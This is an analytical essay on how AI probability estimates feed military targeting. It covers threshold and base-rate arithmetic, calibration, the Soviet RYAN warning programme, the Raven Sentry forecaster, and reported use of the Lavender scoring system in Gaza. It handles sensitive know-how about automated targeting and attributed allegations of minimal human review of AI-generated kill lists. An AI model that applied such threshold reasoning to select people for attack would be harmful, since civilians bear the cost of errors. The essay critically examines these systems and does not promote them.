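# AI probability estimates and weapons systems: where the boundary lies in military decision support

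## How an estimate becomes an attack: the terms and the steps

Military decision support systems are computer programs that help armed forces decide what to do, including whom to attack. Autonomous weapon systems are weapons that, once activated by a person, select and attack targets without further human action. Both increasingly use artificial intelligence, and both rely on estimates, which are outputs that give the likelihood of something as a probability, a score or a rating. A forecast that a town will be attacked this week is an estimate, and so is a number beside a shape in a drone video showing that the shape is probably a tank. An officer may consider an estimate before deciding what to do, or a system may launch a missile automatically when the estimate passes a set level. Many systems fall between these two cases, and governments, companies and lawyers disagree about the point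 at which advice becomes part of a weapon.

Decision support programs date from the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), and the early ones relied on intricate decision trees that people wrote by hand. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, with the same output every time for the same input. Developers now train models on large volumes of data instead, and the models extract patterns that nobody wrote down. These newer programs recognise vehicles in imagery, sift telephone calls and rate people by how closely they resemble known fighters. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that the word "support" implies that the software strengthens the human role, although it sometimes weakens that role.

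### One truck through the targeting cycle

Armed forces organise attacks in a repeating sequence called the targeting cycle. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (November 2021), divides it into six phases: setting objectives, developing targets, analysing capabilities, the commander's decision, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reduces these to four and adds that in practice the phases overlap, repeat and run in both directions.

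In a hypothetical case, a flatbed truck is parked beside a barn some way behind enemy lines. Its tarpaulin may cover a rocket launcher or irrigation pipe.

A satellite photographs the barn, a drone films it, and a receiver picks up a radio transmission nearby. An image-recognition model detects the truck, draws a box around it and labels it "rocket launcher". So far, software has only described what appears to be there. A second program combines the image with the radio signal and the truck's movements over the past week and produces a score of 0.87. It may also make predictions, for instance that the truck will move before dawn.

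The next step is target nomination, in which a person or program proposes the truck for attack. Software that does this is making a recommendation. In NATO's procedure, the truck joins a list of candidates and goes to a validation board, where operations, intelligence and legal staff check whether attacking it would serve the commander's aims, whether the sources are credible and whether the attack would be lawful. The main law here is international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, and three of its duties matter from this point on. Distinction permits attacks on fighters and military objects but not on civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the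 target and to avoid or minimize civilian harm.

Planners then choose a weapon. They calculate how likely each option is to do the damage they want and estimate how many civilians it might hurt. Software can recommend which weapon to use on which target. Targeting has long involved uncertain numbers. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes targeting as "inherently estimative and anticipatory" and lists the probability of damage among the inputs to this step. If the commander approves, the truck goes on a prioritised list, which in NATO counts as a formal order to engage.

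Some targets, such as a truck that may leave before dawn, will probably be gone before a targeting board can meet. Doctrine therefore separates deliberate targeting, for targets that staff have time to plan for, from dynamic targeting, for targets identified too late for that planning. Dynamic targeting normally takes place within the current 24-hour period. Fast software is most appealing in dynamic targeting, where people also have the least time to question its output.

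The next step is engagement, the use of force against the selected target. The aircrew has to find the truck again and confirm what it is. NATO calls this positive identification and defines it as providing "reasonable certainty" that the object is a valid military objective, but the definition gives no percentage. Software can act at this step, because a weapon can match the truck to a stored profile and release itself. During assessment, which comes afterwards, staff compare images from before and after the strike, with or without software, and recommend whether to strike again.

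Different kinds of mistakes can enter at any of these steps. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates three things: the legal judgment that a class of things, such as rocket launchers, is a lawful target; the classification of an object as a member of that class; and the identification of the object in the sights as the one that staff classified earlier. NATO's bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade in 1999 was an identification error, because the attackers mistook the embassy, which nobody had judged to be a military objective, for a different building. Wolf observes that soldiers who meet an enemy in the field typically need only to classify or only to identify. A process that picks a person out of stored data needs both, because somebody must then find that person. Classification and identification each add their own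 false positives, meaning harmless people or objects that end up classed as targets.

### Software that advises and weapons that fire

Blanchard and Bruun compare the two kinds of system by their role in the decision. A decision support system can describe, predict or recommend, in any combination and at almost any phase of the cycle, while a person interprets the output and makes the decision. An autonomous weapon system works only in the execution phase, where it carries out a decision that people made earlier in general terms, such as to attack vehicles that match a certain profile in a certain area until a certain hour. It does not need to contain any AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapon systems.

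An autonomous weapon that mistakes the pipe truck for a launcher attacks it unless something stops the weapon, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system leads to an attack only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore call the weapon's risk direct and the support system's risk indirect. To reduce the direct risk, designers and commanders restrict target types, area and duration beforehand and build in ways to intervene. Reducing the indirect risk depends on ensuring that users can challenge, correct or disregard an output.

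A system has a human in the loop if it cannot use force until a person approves, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself but a person can stop it. Wolf says that decision support systems have a human in the loop by definition.

A definition does not offer much protection, though. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, follows a 30-year-old called Christo whose phone enters an area under surveillance. Software rates his likelihood of belonging to the opposing army at seven out of ten, which is the cut-off. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, some of it machine-translated from a dialect they cannot read. They skip part of it and confirm. This process fits the definition, even though the human in the loop contributes almost nothing. The story is invented and its makers are critics of the technology, so it is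 not evidence of how often such things happen.

Blanchard and Bruun worry that, with enough speed and automation bias, people can end up using a support system as a de facto autonomous weapon. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgment. The same hardware can also allow different degrees of autonomy. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator fires, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires. The Pentagon's definitions add a middle category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has chosen.

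### The threshold

A threshold converts an estimate, such as a score of 0.87, into a yes or a no. It is the level the estimate must reach before it triggers an alert, a nomination or a shot. Decision theory has a standard way to choose the threshold.

Let p be the probability that the truck carries a launcher. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrong attack (FP for false positive) and C_FN the cost of missing a real launcher (FN for false negative). An attack is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding fire is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Attacking is the cheaper choice when

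(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN). Dividing by the bracket gives the rule: attack when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) states the rule for setting the threshold. The threshold is 0.5 when wrong attacks and missed targets are treated as equally serious errors. It rises if wrong attacks are treated as more serious, and falls if they are treated as less serious.

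Suppose a headquarters decides that wrongly destroying a farmer's truck is four times as bad as letting a launcher go. The threshold for attacking is then 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses the same ratio as an example. The estimate for the truck is 0.87, which is above the threshold, so the headquarters attacks. Suppose another headquarters sets the ratio at nineteen to one, because the truck has a driver and the barn may have a family in it. The threshold rises to 19/20 = 0.95, and this headquarters does not attack. The sensors, the model and the truck are the same in both cases. The two headquarters differ only over how much a wrongful death matters, which is a question of values that better sensors would not settle.

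The formula can also be used to work out the relative weight of the two errors from the threshold. Anyone who sets a threshold of 0.7 on a true probability is treating one wrong attack as equal to about 2.3 missed targets (0.7 divided by 0.3), whether or not they thought of it that way. They may have made that choice months earlier, since Blanchard and Bruun point out that both kinds of system can push targeting decisions back to the design and development stages. The officer on shift may see a flagged truck but not the ratio implied by the threshold.

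The rule's single threshold assumes that each kind of error does the same harm in every case, but a mistaken strike beside a school is likely to do more harm than one beside an empty barn. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes that each case can have its own threshold when the harm varies. The law also requires more than weighing the harm from errors. Attacking civilians on purpose is unlawful whatever the expected benefit. An attack on a truck that certainly carries a launcher can still be disproportionate if a crowd surrounds it. When there is doubt about whether an object normally used by civilians is contributing to military action, NATO presumes that it is not.

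The consequences of an error also depend on what the threshold triggers. According to Wood and colleagues, the American data-analysis company Palantir advertises automatic notifications in its MetaConstellation platform that follow rules the user has set. A false notification takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, so a low threshold makes sense there. It makes much less sense if the notification leads towards a strike and the checks in between have become a formality.

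### Rare targets and long lists

A detector with an excellent record can still be wrong about most of the people it flags if real targets are rare. For example, a program might screen a territory of 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are fighters, and flag 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 fighters, miss 100, and flag 9,990 people who are not fighters. Only about 8% of the 10,890 people flagged would be fighters. The program's overall accuracy would still be about 99%, because it would classify 989,910 of the million people correctly.

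For 80% of the names to be fighters, with detection unchanged, developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,400. Alternatively, the army could change whom it scores. If it runs the same program on 10,000 people of whom 1,000 are fighters, the program flags 900 fighters and 90 others, so 91% of the names are fighters. This improvement comes entirely from the base rate, the share of fighters in the population before anyone applies the software, which has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. A test result from one population is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the program's list will be in another.

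Commanders can also raise the threshold, but stricter accuracy standards let more real targets slip through, as Wolf notes.

Base rates also affect individual scores. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, and its scores are accurate for that mixture, but they then run it on the million people. Under Silva Filho and colleagues' adjustment, a person must now score above 0.999, rather than 0.5, to be more likely than not a fighter. Someone who scores 0.9 has less than a 1% chance of being one.

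### When a score is not a probability

The threshold rule works only if p is well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Weather forecasters worked on calibration long before computer scientists did. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days with that forecast. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. The forecaster put the chance of rain between 40 and 49% on 15 occasions, and it rained on 8 of them (53%), so those forecasts were a little low. Checking calibration requires many forecasts.

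Recognition software can fail the same test badly. According to Silva Filho and colleagues, many machine learning methods produce overconfident models unless developers take special measures in training. Of the objects such a model scores at 0.95, perhaps only 80% are launchers. Other scores were never probabilities. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, outputs a distance from a dividing line, which engineers convert to a number between 0 and 1. Christo's seven out of ten may be a rating of this sort. It could rank him above every six without implying that 70% of sevens are fighters. Raw scores only rank cases, so the cost formula needs calibrated probabilities, as *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on cost-sensitive decisions, makes explicit.

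Developers can repair a badly calibrated model by comparing its scores with known outcomes in data held out of training, then fitting a correction. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), which concerns medical classifiers, points out that a model can be calibrated only at the decision threshold, since scores above and below it just need to be in the right order. That is no longer enough once somebody moves the threshold because the costs or the base rate have changed.

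Armies are also badly placed to compare estimates with outcomes. A weather forecaster knows by the next evening whether it rained. But a strike can destroy the evidence of what a truck was carrying, and if nobody strikes the truck, nobody may ever learn. The standard corrections also assume that only costs and base rates have changed from the setting where the classifier's makers calibrated it. If an enemy buys different trucks or better camouflage, that assumption fails, and the screen may still show a probability of 0.87 even if that estimate is no longer reliable.

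### Four connections between an estimate and a weapon

However accurate an estimate is, its effect depends on who or what receives it. In the loosest arrangement, an intelligence officer reads "0.87, probable launcher" in a briefing and can weigh it against other reports, ask for another drone pass or ignore it. Before the truck is hit, someone has to propose an attack and take it through the rest of the cycle.

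An estimate is more closely connected to an attack when it creates a nomination. Once the truck's score passes the threshold, the software adds the truck to the candidate list without anyone choosing to put it there. Validation, choice of weapon and approval still follow, and a person can refuse at each step. But the people at those steps work from what the software selected and may never look at what it passed over. Blanchard and Bruun make this point about software that ranks targets, saying that it influences which potential targets the user sees and concentrates on.

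One step closer to the attack, the software has already paired the truck with a weapon, and an approval click sends the strike order to the unit that will fire. Blanchard and Bruun report that some experimental programmes connect support software to fire control, the equipment and software that aim and release a weapon, so that the support software cues the weapon for the user. The person can still say no, but there are no longer telephone calls and second readings during which somebody might have noticed the irrigation pipe.

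In the most direct arrangement, the weapon fires automatically when the estimate passes the threshold, and a person has at most a chance to stop it in time.

The term "decision support" is starting to cover more of this range. Wood and colleagues place such software in the first three stages of "observe, orient, decide, act", a model of decision-making introduced by the American colonel John Boyd. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines it as software that can "ingest, generate, share, and act upon information". Acting upon information could mean forwarding a file to a colleague or transmitting a strike order. If someone sets a threshold of 0.80 for referring possible trucks to an analyst, the software can use the same threshold for firing at them, even though a mistaken shot does far more harm than wasting half an hour of an analyst's time.

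## Forecasts given only to people: the Soviet RYAN programme and Raven Sentry

An estimate used only in briefings seems the safest kind, because nothing happens until a person decides to act on it. Two intelligence systems produced estimates of this kind, and neither was linked to a weapon. In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, ran a programme called RYAN, short for the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to detect preparations for an American nuclear first strike. In 2019 and 2020, American officers in Kabul developed Raven Sentry, a model that forecast insurgent attacks in Afghanistan.

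### A score for Soviet strength

The most detailed account of RYAN's computer model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. It draws on defectors and other secret sources, and the version released in 2015 is partly redacted. According to the review, the KGB built the model in the 1970s and started using it in 1979. The model held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered fresh data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour pool and currency reserves.

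The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and rated the Soviet Union against it. The KGB's experts thought the country would be safe from a first strike at 60 and would have a comfortable margin at 70. They regarded 40 as critical. By 1984 the score had dropped to 45. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, is said to have received monthly reports.

This score measured Soviet power relative to American power, not the probability of an attack. It would have been 45 whether or not anyone in Washington wanted a war. The KGB's analysts treated a low score as a sign of danger because they assumed that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. Yuri Andropov, the KGB chairman who launched the search for signs of an attack, had doubts about that assumption. In 1981 he told East Germany's security minister that the Americans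 wanted superiority so that they could declare "checkmate" without starting a war, according to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of translated East German files with commentary.

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage in the Board's review adds that the Soviet Union would attack pre-emptively within a few weeks, but the missing words make it unclear who made this claim or how reliable the source was. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, which apparently was not connected to military operational plans. But the Board suspected that the leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers, took a number seriously.

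### Car parks, blood banks and paintings

Moscow could not tell from a strength score when an attack was coming. In May 1981 Andropov told a KGB conference that an American first strike was possible and made warning of one the service's top priority. KGB stations abroad then had to look for signs of preparation. *Indicators to recognize adversarial preparations for a surprise nuclear missile attack* (1984), a 40-page catalogue held by the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, sorts the signs into political and military activity, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. The list eventually reached 292 indicators.

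Some RYAN indicators were obviously relevant, such as changes in how NATO transmitted nuclear orders. Others were stranger. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles's history based on archives across the former Soviet bloc, mentions unusually full car parks at the White House, officials leaving dinners abruptly, large blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and the removal of documents to hardened archives. The Board lists the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings.

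Schaefer, Jones and Fischer explain that the KGB and the Stasi relied on signs people could see and count because they had no agents with access to an American decision to launch. Fischer, a former CIA officer, thinks some indicators simply mirrored how the Soviet bloc would have prepared for war. Jones finds the full catalogue more sensible than earlier accounts suggested, and notes that it included the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war.

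KGB officers saw some of the difficulties. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records a briefing by the KGB general Lev Shapkin to the East German foreign intelligence service, which Markus Wolf headed. Shapkin said that about a third of American nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real attack might produce few of the listed signs. He also warned against being deceived by the many Western measures that looked like preparations for an attack. He proposed keeping only indicators of steps an attacker could not skip.

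The usefulness of a sign depends on how much more often it appears before an attack than at other times. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a strike is being prepared in a given fortnight, and that a full car park is twice as likely during preparations as at other times. A full car park then raises the chance to about 1 in 5,000. Ten independent signs of that strength multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, and raise the chance to about 9%. But if a single military exercise explains all ten, they are worth little more than one sign, and the chance stays near 1 in 5,000.

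According to Fischer's reading of the files, the two services do not seem to have ranked the indicators or given them numerical weights, and they never fully dealt with false positives. The files do not show whether any number of signs would have counted as a warning. In 1986 the East Germans reported that they could cover 226 of the 292 indicators, a measure of how much they were watching rather than how likely war was.

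### Reports written to satisfy the request

In February 1983 Moscow ordered its stations in NATO countries to report on preparations for an attack every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. According to the Board, none of the political officers working on RYAN at the London station believed that an attack was close, and two complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the station was partly to blame, since it had been sending alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow's demand. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later described a "vicious circle" in which officers had to report alarming information whether or not they believed it, and Moscow became alarmed and asked for more.

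If a station reports a full car park because Moscow wants such reports, the report is as likely to arrive in peacetime as before a war, so it should not change the odds of war. By the arithmetic above, an analyst in Moscow who still treats each report as doubling the odds will reach a probability of 9% after ten of them, although the officers who wrote them saw nothing unusual.

The evidence for this loop concerns people more than the computer. The Board describes the strength model and the search for signs as parts of one programme, but much of the data it lists for the model came from Soviet ministries, and the Board does not show that reports from London changed the score. The loop required only that officers knew what headquarters wanted and that headquarters counted their replies as independent evidence. The KGB took one precaution that might have helped. Its new RYAN division gave field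 units tasks derived from the indicator list but withheld the list itself, partly for secrecy and partly, according to Markus Wolf's note, to "avoid boilerplate language".

The Americans may have unintentionally added to the false signs. The Board quotes an FBI finding that American agencies running double agents had sometimes passed on material that the Soviets could take as evidence of plans for a pre-emptive attack.

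### How close 1983 came to war

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The Board lists unusual Soviet activity around those dates. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them, some aircraft were kept at 30 minutes' readiness around the clock, and Soviet air units suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November. The Board concluded that Soviet leaders were genuinely worried, that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge, and that the United States may have put relations "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that had sought the review's release for 12 years, published it and said it showed that the war scare was real.

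Miles disputes the story of a near-war, which he traces mostly to Gordievsky's recollections, repeated by later authors. He finds no documents showing that Soviet-bloc leaders considered a pre-emptive strike or believed the Able Archer exercise was cover for an attack. Soviet memoirs that discuss the period's other crises do not mention the exercise. About a month before it began, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the fundamental decisions about RYAN had not yet been made. Miles concludes that RYAN was still a research project whose computers few people trusted, and that nobody would have started a nuclear war based on its output.

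Joseph Torigian (2021), in *H-Diplo Article Review 1024*, finds this persuasive and warns against reconstructing Soviet thinking from American files. He suggests that the satellite false alarm of September 1983 may reveal more about stability in a crisis than Able Archer does.

Miles has the better evidence on whether RYAN nearly caused a war, because he uses the records of the governments that would have acted on it, but he does not refute everything in the Board's review. Soviet air units could have gone on alert as a precaution without any leader planning to strike first, and most KGB archives remain closed. The two accounts also conflict about when the computer was working. The Board describes it as producing monthly reports for the Politburo years before Miles's documents show a finished system.

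The Board was alarmed by Soviet forecasters and equally critical of American ones. In 1984 the American intelligence agencies had stated flatly that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board wanted analysts to rate both how likely each possible explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Propaganda may have been the most likely explanation for Soviet talk of war, but mistaking real fear for propaganda would have been far more dangerous than the opposite mistake. The rule for setting a threshold according to the harm from each kind of error rests on the same reasoning.

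### Raven Sentry

Raven Sentry's task was easier, because insurgents in Afghanistan attacked often enough for a model to learn from past cases. Thomas Spahr, an American colonel, described the project in *Raven Sentry* (2024), an article in the US Army journal *Parameters*. The intelligence staff in Kabul was losing many of its usual sources as American troops left and bases closed. A small group of officers worked with Silicon Valley engineers on a model that could use mostly public information to warn of attacks.

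The developers trained Raven Sentry on records of earlier attacks, some from the Soviet war in the 1980s, since insurgents often returned to the same places at the same time of year. It combined these patterns with weather, the calendar, news reports, social media and commercial satellite images, and issued a warning when an attack on a particular district or provincial centre was likely. Analysts responded to a warning by first examining the place with other intelligence sources.

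Spahr reports that by October 2020 the model was about 70% accurate, similar to human analysts, and worked much faster. According to *The Economist*'s *How America built an AI tool to predict Taliban attacks* (2024), this meant that when the model gave an attack its highest probability, 80 to 90%, an attack followed 70% of the time, so the model was somewhat overconfident.

The figure does not cover attacks that came without a warning. If insurgents carried out 100 attacks and the model issued ten top-level warnings, seven of them correct, it would score 70% despite missing 93 attacks. The figure also depends on how often each place came under attack. In a district attacked in seven weeks out of ten, a warning every week would also score 70%.

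If guards respond to a warning and the insurgents call off the attack, the forecast counts as wrong even though it may have saved lives. A model could also create a subtler version of RYAN's loop. If analysts send drones to the places it flags, they will record more suspicious activity there than in places nobody is watching, and a model later trained on those records will flag the same places again. There is no evidence that this happened with Raven Sentry, which ran only briefly and ended when the United States withdrew from Afghanistan in August 2021. Spahr expected future adversaries to learn how to trick such systems and corrupt their data.

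### What AI forecasters can do in 2026

AI forecasting has improved a lot since then. In spring 2026, Metaculus, a website where people and programs predict public events, ran a contest in which 173 AI forecasting bots answered 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions and finished only slightly ahead of the best bots. A year earlier, the gap had been 20 points. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August, a statistical tie.

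AI systems have also risen in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven analyses, reports that bots run by Metaculus placed 37th of 551 entrants in summer 2025 and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. In September 2026 AI systems took the first two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

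The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on another test. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Dominus objected in *The Copier Line* (2026) that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on some questions. Among forecasters with enough settled market questions to test, no human or machine reliably beat that price. Matching a good price is an achievement, but an intelligence officer trying to predict a secret attack has no such price to start from.

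Typical Metaculus questions asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. Companies publish the answers within months and have little reason to disguise every step towards them, whereas an attacker does have reason to. In November 1983 Soviet commanders ordered many of their preparations to take place secretly, and the Board doubted that American intelligence would have detected as many signs of a real mobilisation as it expected to.

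Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score. RYAN's fortnightly reports, continued for ten years, would have amounted to 260 forecasts, and the right answer every time was "no attack". A forecaster who always put the chance of attack at zero would have had a perfect record. Ten years of peace would also hardly distinguish two estimates that differ by a factor of ten. If the chance of attack had been 1 in 1,000 each fortnight, the probability of ten peaceful years would have been about 77%. At 1 in 10,000, it would have been about 97%.

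An earlier CIA review, which the Board quotes, studied American estimates that failed before major events. Each case involved a break with the past and an outcome that at first seemed unlikely. A model trained on the past can answer most questions very well and still fail in cases like these. Frequent attacks of the kind Raven Sentry forecast provide enough outcomes to check a model against, so it should do better with them, at least until the attackers change their habits.

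### What a forecast changes without a weapon

RYAN redirected the work of a large organisation, even though it could not launch weapons. The KGB set aside 300 posts for it, and East Germany built a parallel warning system. When the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, KGB and military intelligence officers in at least two missions abroad went on alert and watched American installations until after the funeral.

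RYAN's effect on the readiness of Soviet nuclear forces is harder to show. From May 1981, submarines under repair had to be able to launch within 48 hours instead of eight days, and in January 1983 the armed forces added a special alert condition for a surprise attack already in progress. But the navy had begun shortening launch times in 1980, before Andropov announced the search for signs of an attack. Fear of a surprise attack probably led to both the forecasts and the faster launch times, and each could then make the other seem more reasonable.

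Higher readiness is also visible to the other side. The Board warned that if Washington wrongly dismissed Soviet fears, it might hold exercises or move forces in ways that would set off the Soviet warning system. Soviet precautions could in turn look like preparations for war to American analysts. Forecasts can lead two countries to frighten each other in this way even if they are never sent to a weapon. A local forecast has similar but smaller effects. If a commander moves guards to the town with the highest score, another town is left with fewer.

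The effects are not always bad. Torigian notes that Ronald Reagan's belief that the Soviets had feared an attack in 1983 helped persuade him to seek a steadier relationship with Moscow, though the belief was at least exaggerated if Miles is right.

During Able Archer, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, had to decide what the signs meant. He saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness to match it. The Board thought the officers in charge had made the right choice, but by "instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them that the Soviets might really be afraid.

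## Scores that mark people as targets: Lavender in Gaza

When Raven Sentry gave a place a high score, analysts looked for more evidence. Lavender, an Israeli program, scored people, and officers who used it say a high score could lead to the bombing of the person's home with almost no further checking.

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, was the first public description of the program. It rests mainly on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, some of whom the article identifies by an initial. All six had served in the Gaza war, which began after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240 on 7 October 2023. The officers did not all make every claim in the article.

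### What the officers described

The officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and that staff investigated each one by hand. After 7 October, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever their rank. B., a senior officer, said Israel did not know who the junior members were because it had not routinely tracked them before the war.

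Lavender supplied the names of suspected militants. Its developers trained it on information about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The program learned which features these people shared, looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, does not name Lavender but gives examples of useful features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The last two are probably much weaker evidence that someone is a militant once a war has started. One officer told Abraham that Palestinians change phones all the time in war, and bombing had forced many families to move.

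The training data may have caused errors too. A source who had worked with the data science team said the data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A model trained on those examples can treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of a militant.

People chose the threshold. In a 2023 lecture about a similar program, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept shouting for more. Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, a number B. called the peak.

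The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the program's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. Before bombing a junior suspect's home, they only had to check that the target was male, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. did this by listening to the person's voice and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, a figure that comes only from B.

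Two officers described a fixed limit on how many civilians the army could kill along with each junior suspect. One put it at 20 and the other at 15. B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, fell to five, and then rose again. Officers said the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in strikes on some senior commanders.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In April 2024 it told *The Guardian* that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, and that the military used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It also denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

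A longer statement, IDF (2024), which the military updated in October 2026, sets out the procedure. Lavender organises intelligence that analysts have already gathered and assessed. A person's presence in the database cannot be the sole basis for treating them as a target. A trained analyst must examine the evidence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. An operational commander, who is never the analyst, then hears from other specialists and decides whether to strike. Each strike needs its own assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm, and the rules forbid attacks on a whole category of people without such an assessment.

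The IDF adds that such tools make mistakes less likely because they give analysts more of the relevant intelligence. This is plausible, since an analyst who can see that a suspect's phone changed hands last month is better informed than one who has only an old file. The military also says that Hamas hides its fighters and equipment among civilians, and the six officers partly agreed.

Much of this reply is about what the rules require, while the officers described what people did, so both could be accurate if staff did not follow the rules. The longer statement denies that Lavender selects targets autonomously but does not address whether it scores people.

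### What later reporting confirmed and disputed

The Washington Post reported on the systems in December 2024, after interviewing more than a dozen people familiar with them. Three of those people said that Lavender scored each person on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. Together with the 2023 lecture, their accounts make the military's denial of any predictive system hard to accept.

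The newspaper found that human checks varied, with analysts taking between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommended target. The rules had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, but two people said the military cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at times staff had to confirm only that the target was male.

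*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites this article for its claim that the early account of approvals within seconds "was likely incorrect". The article only partly supports that claim. It describes vetting that lasted minutes or hours, which is evidence against approval within seconds being the norm, but it also reports the same male-only check that B. described. The accounts are easiest to reconcile if practice varied between units and from week to week.

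The officers' dates do not quite agree either. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war, until the army stopped it to save bombs. Others said permission to adopt Lavender's lists came about two weeks in, and the tracking lists grew to tens of thousands of names some weeks later. If E. is right, much of the bombing of junior suspects happened before the lists had blanket approval.

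*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published in the war's ninth month by RUSI, a British defence research institute, cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify claims about the systems without access to them. It still judges that the evidence suggests the Israeli military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

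### What a 10% error rate means

If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who were not militants. The 90% accuracy figure came from a sample of the list itself, so it already accounts for how rare militants are among Gaza's residents. The 3,700 would be about one in 600 of the residents who were not militants, so the error rate looks tiny when measured against that population.

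Because the sample had 300 people, the true error rate could, from chance alone, be anywhere from about 6.6% to 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on the full list. The larger doubt is about what the staff counted as correct. According to Abraham, they checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government and employed its police. If some of those who passed were police officers or clerks, the share of actual fighters was below 90%.

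The 90% also applies only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. Suppose, with invented figures, that the list had 25,000 names, of which 2,500 were wrong, and the army lowers the threshold until the list reaches 37,000. The 12,000 new people all have lower scores than anyone already on the list, so a larger share of them will be civilians, say 30%, or 3,600. The list has grown by about half, but the number of wrong names has more than doubled, to 6,100, and the overall error rate has risen from 10% to 16%. B. said that a lower threshold did bring in civil defence workers and police officers. An officer who still trusted the original 90% would not have known how much less accurate the added names were.

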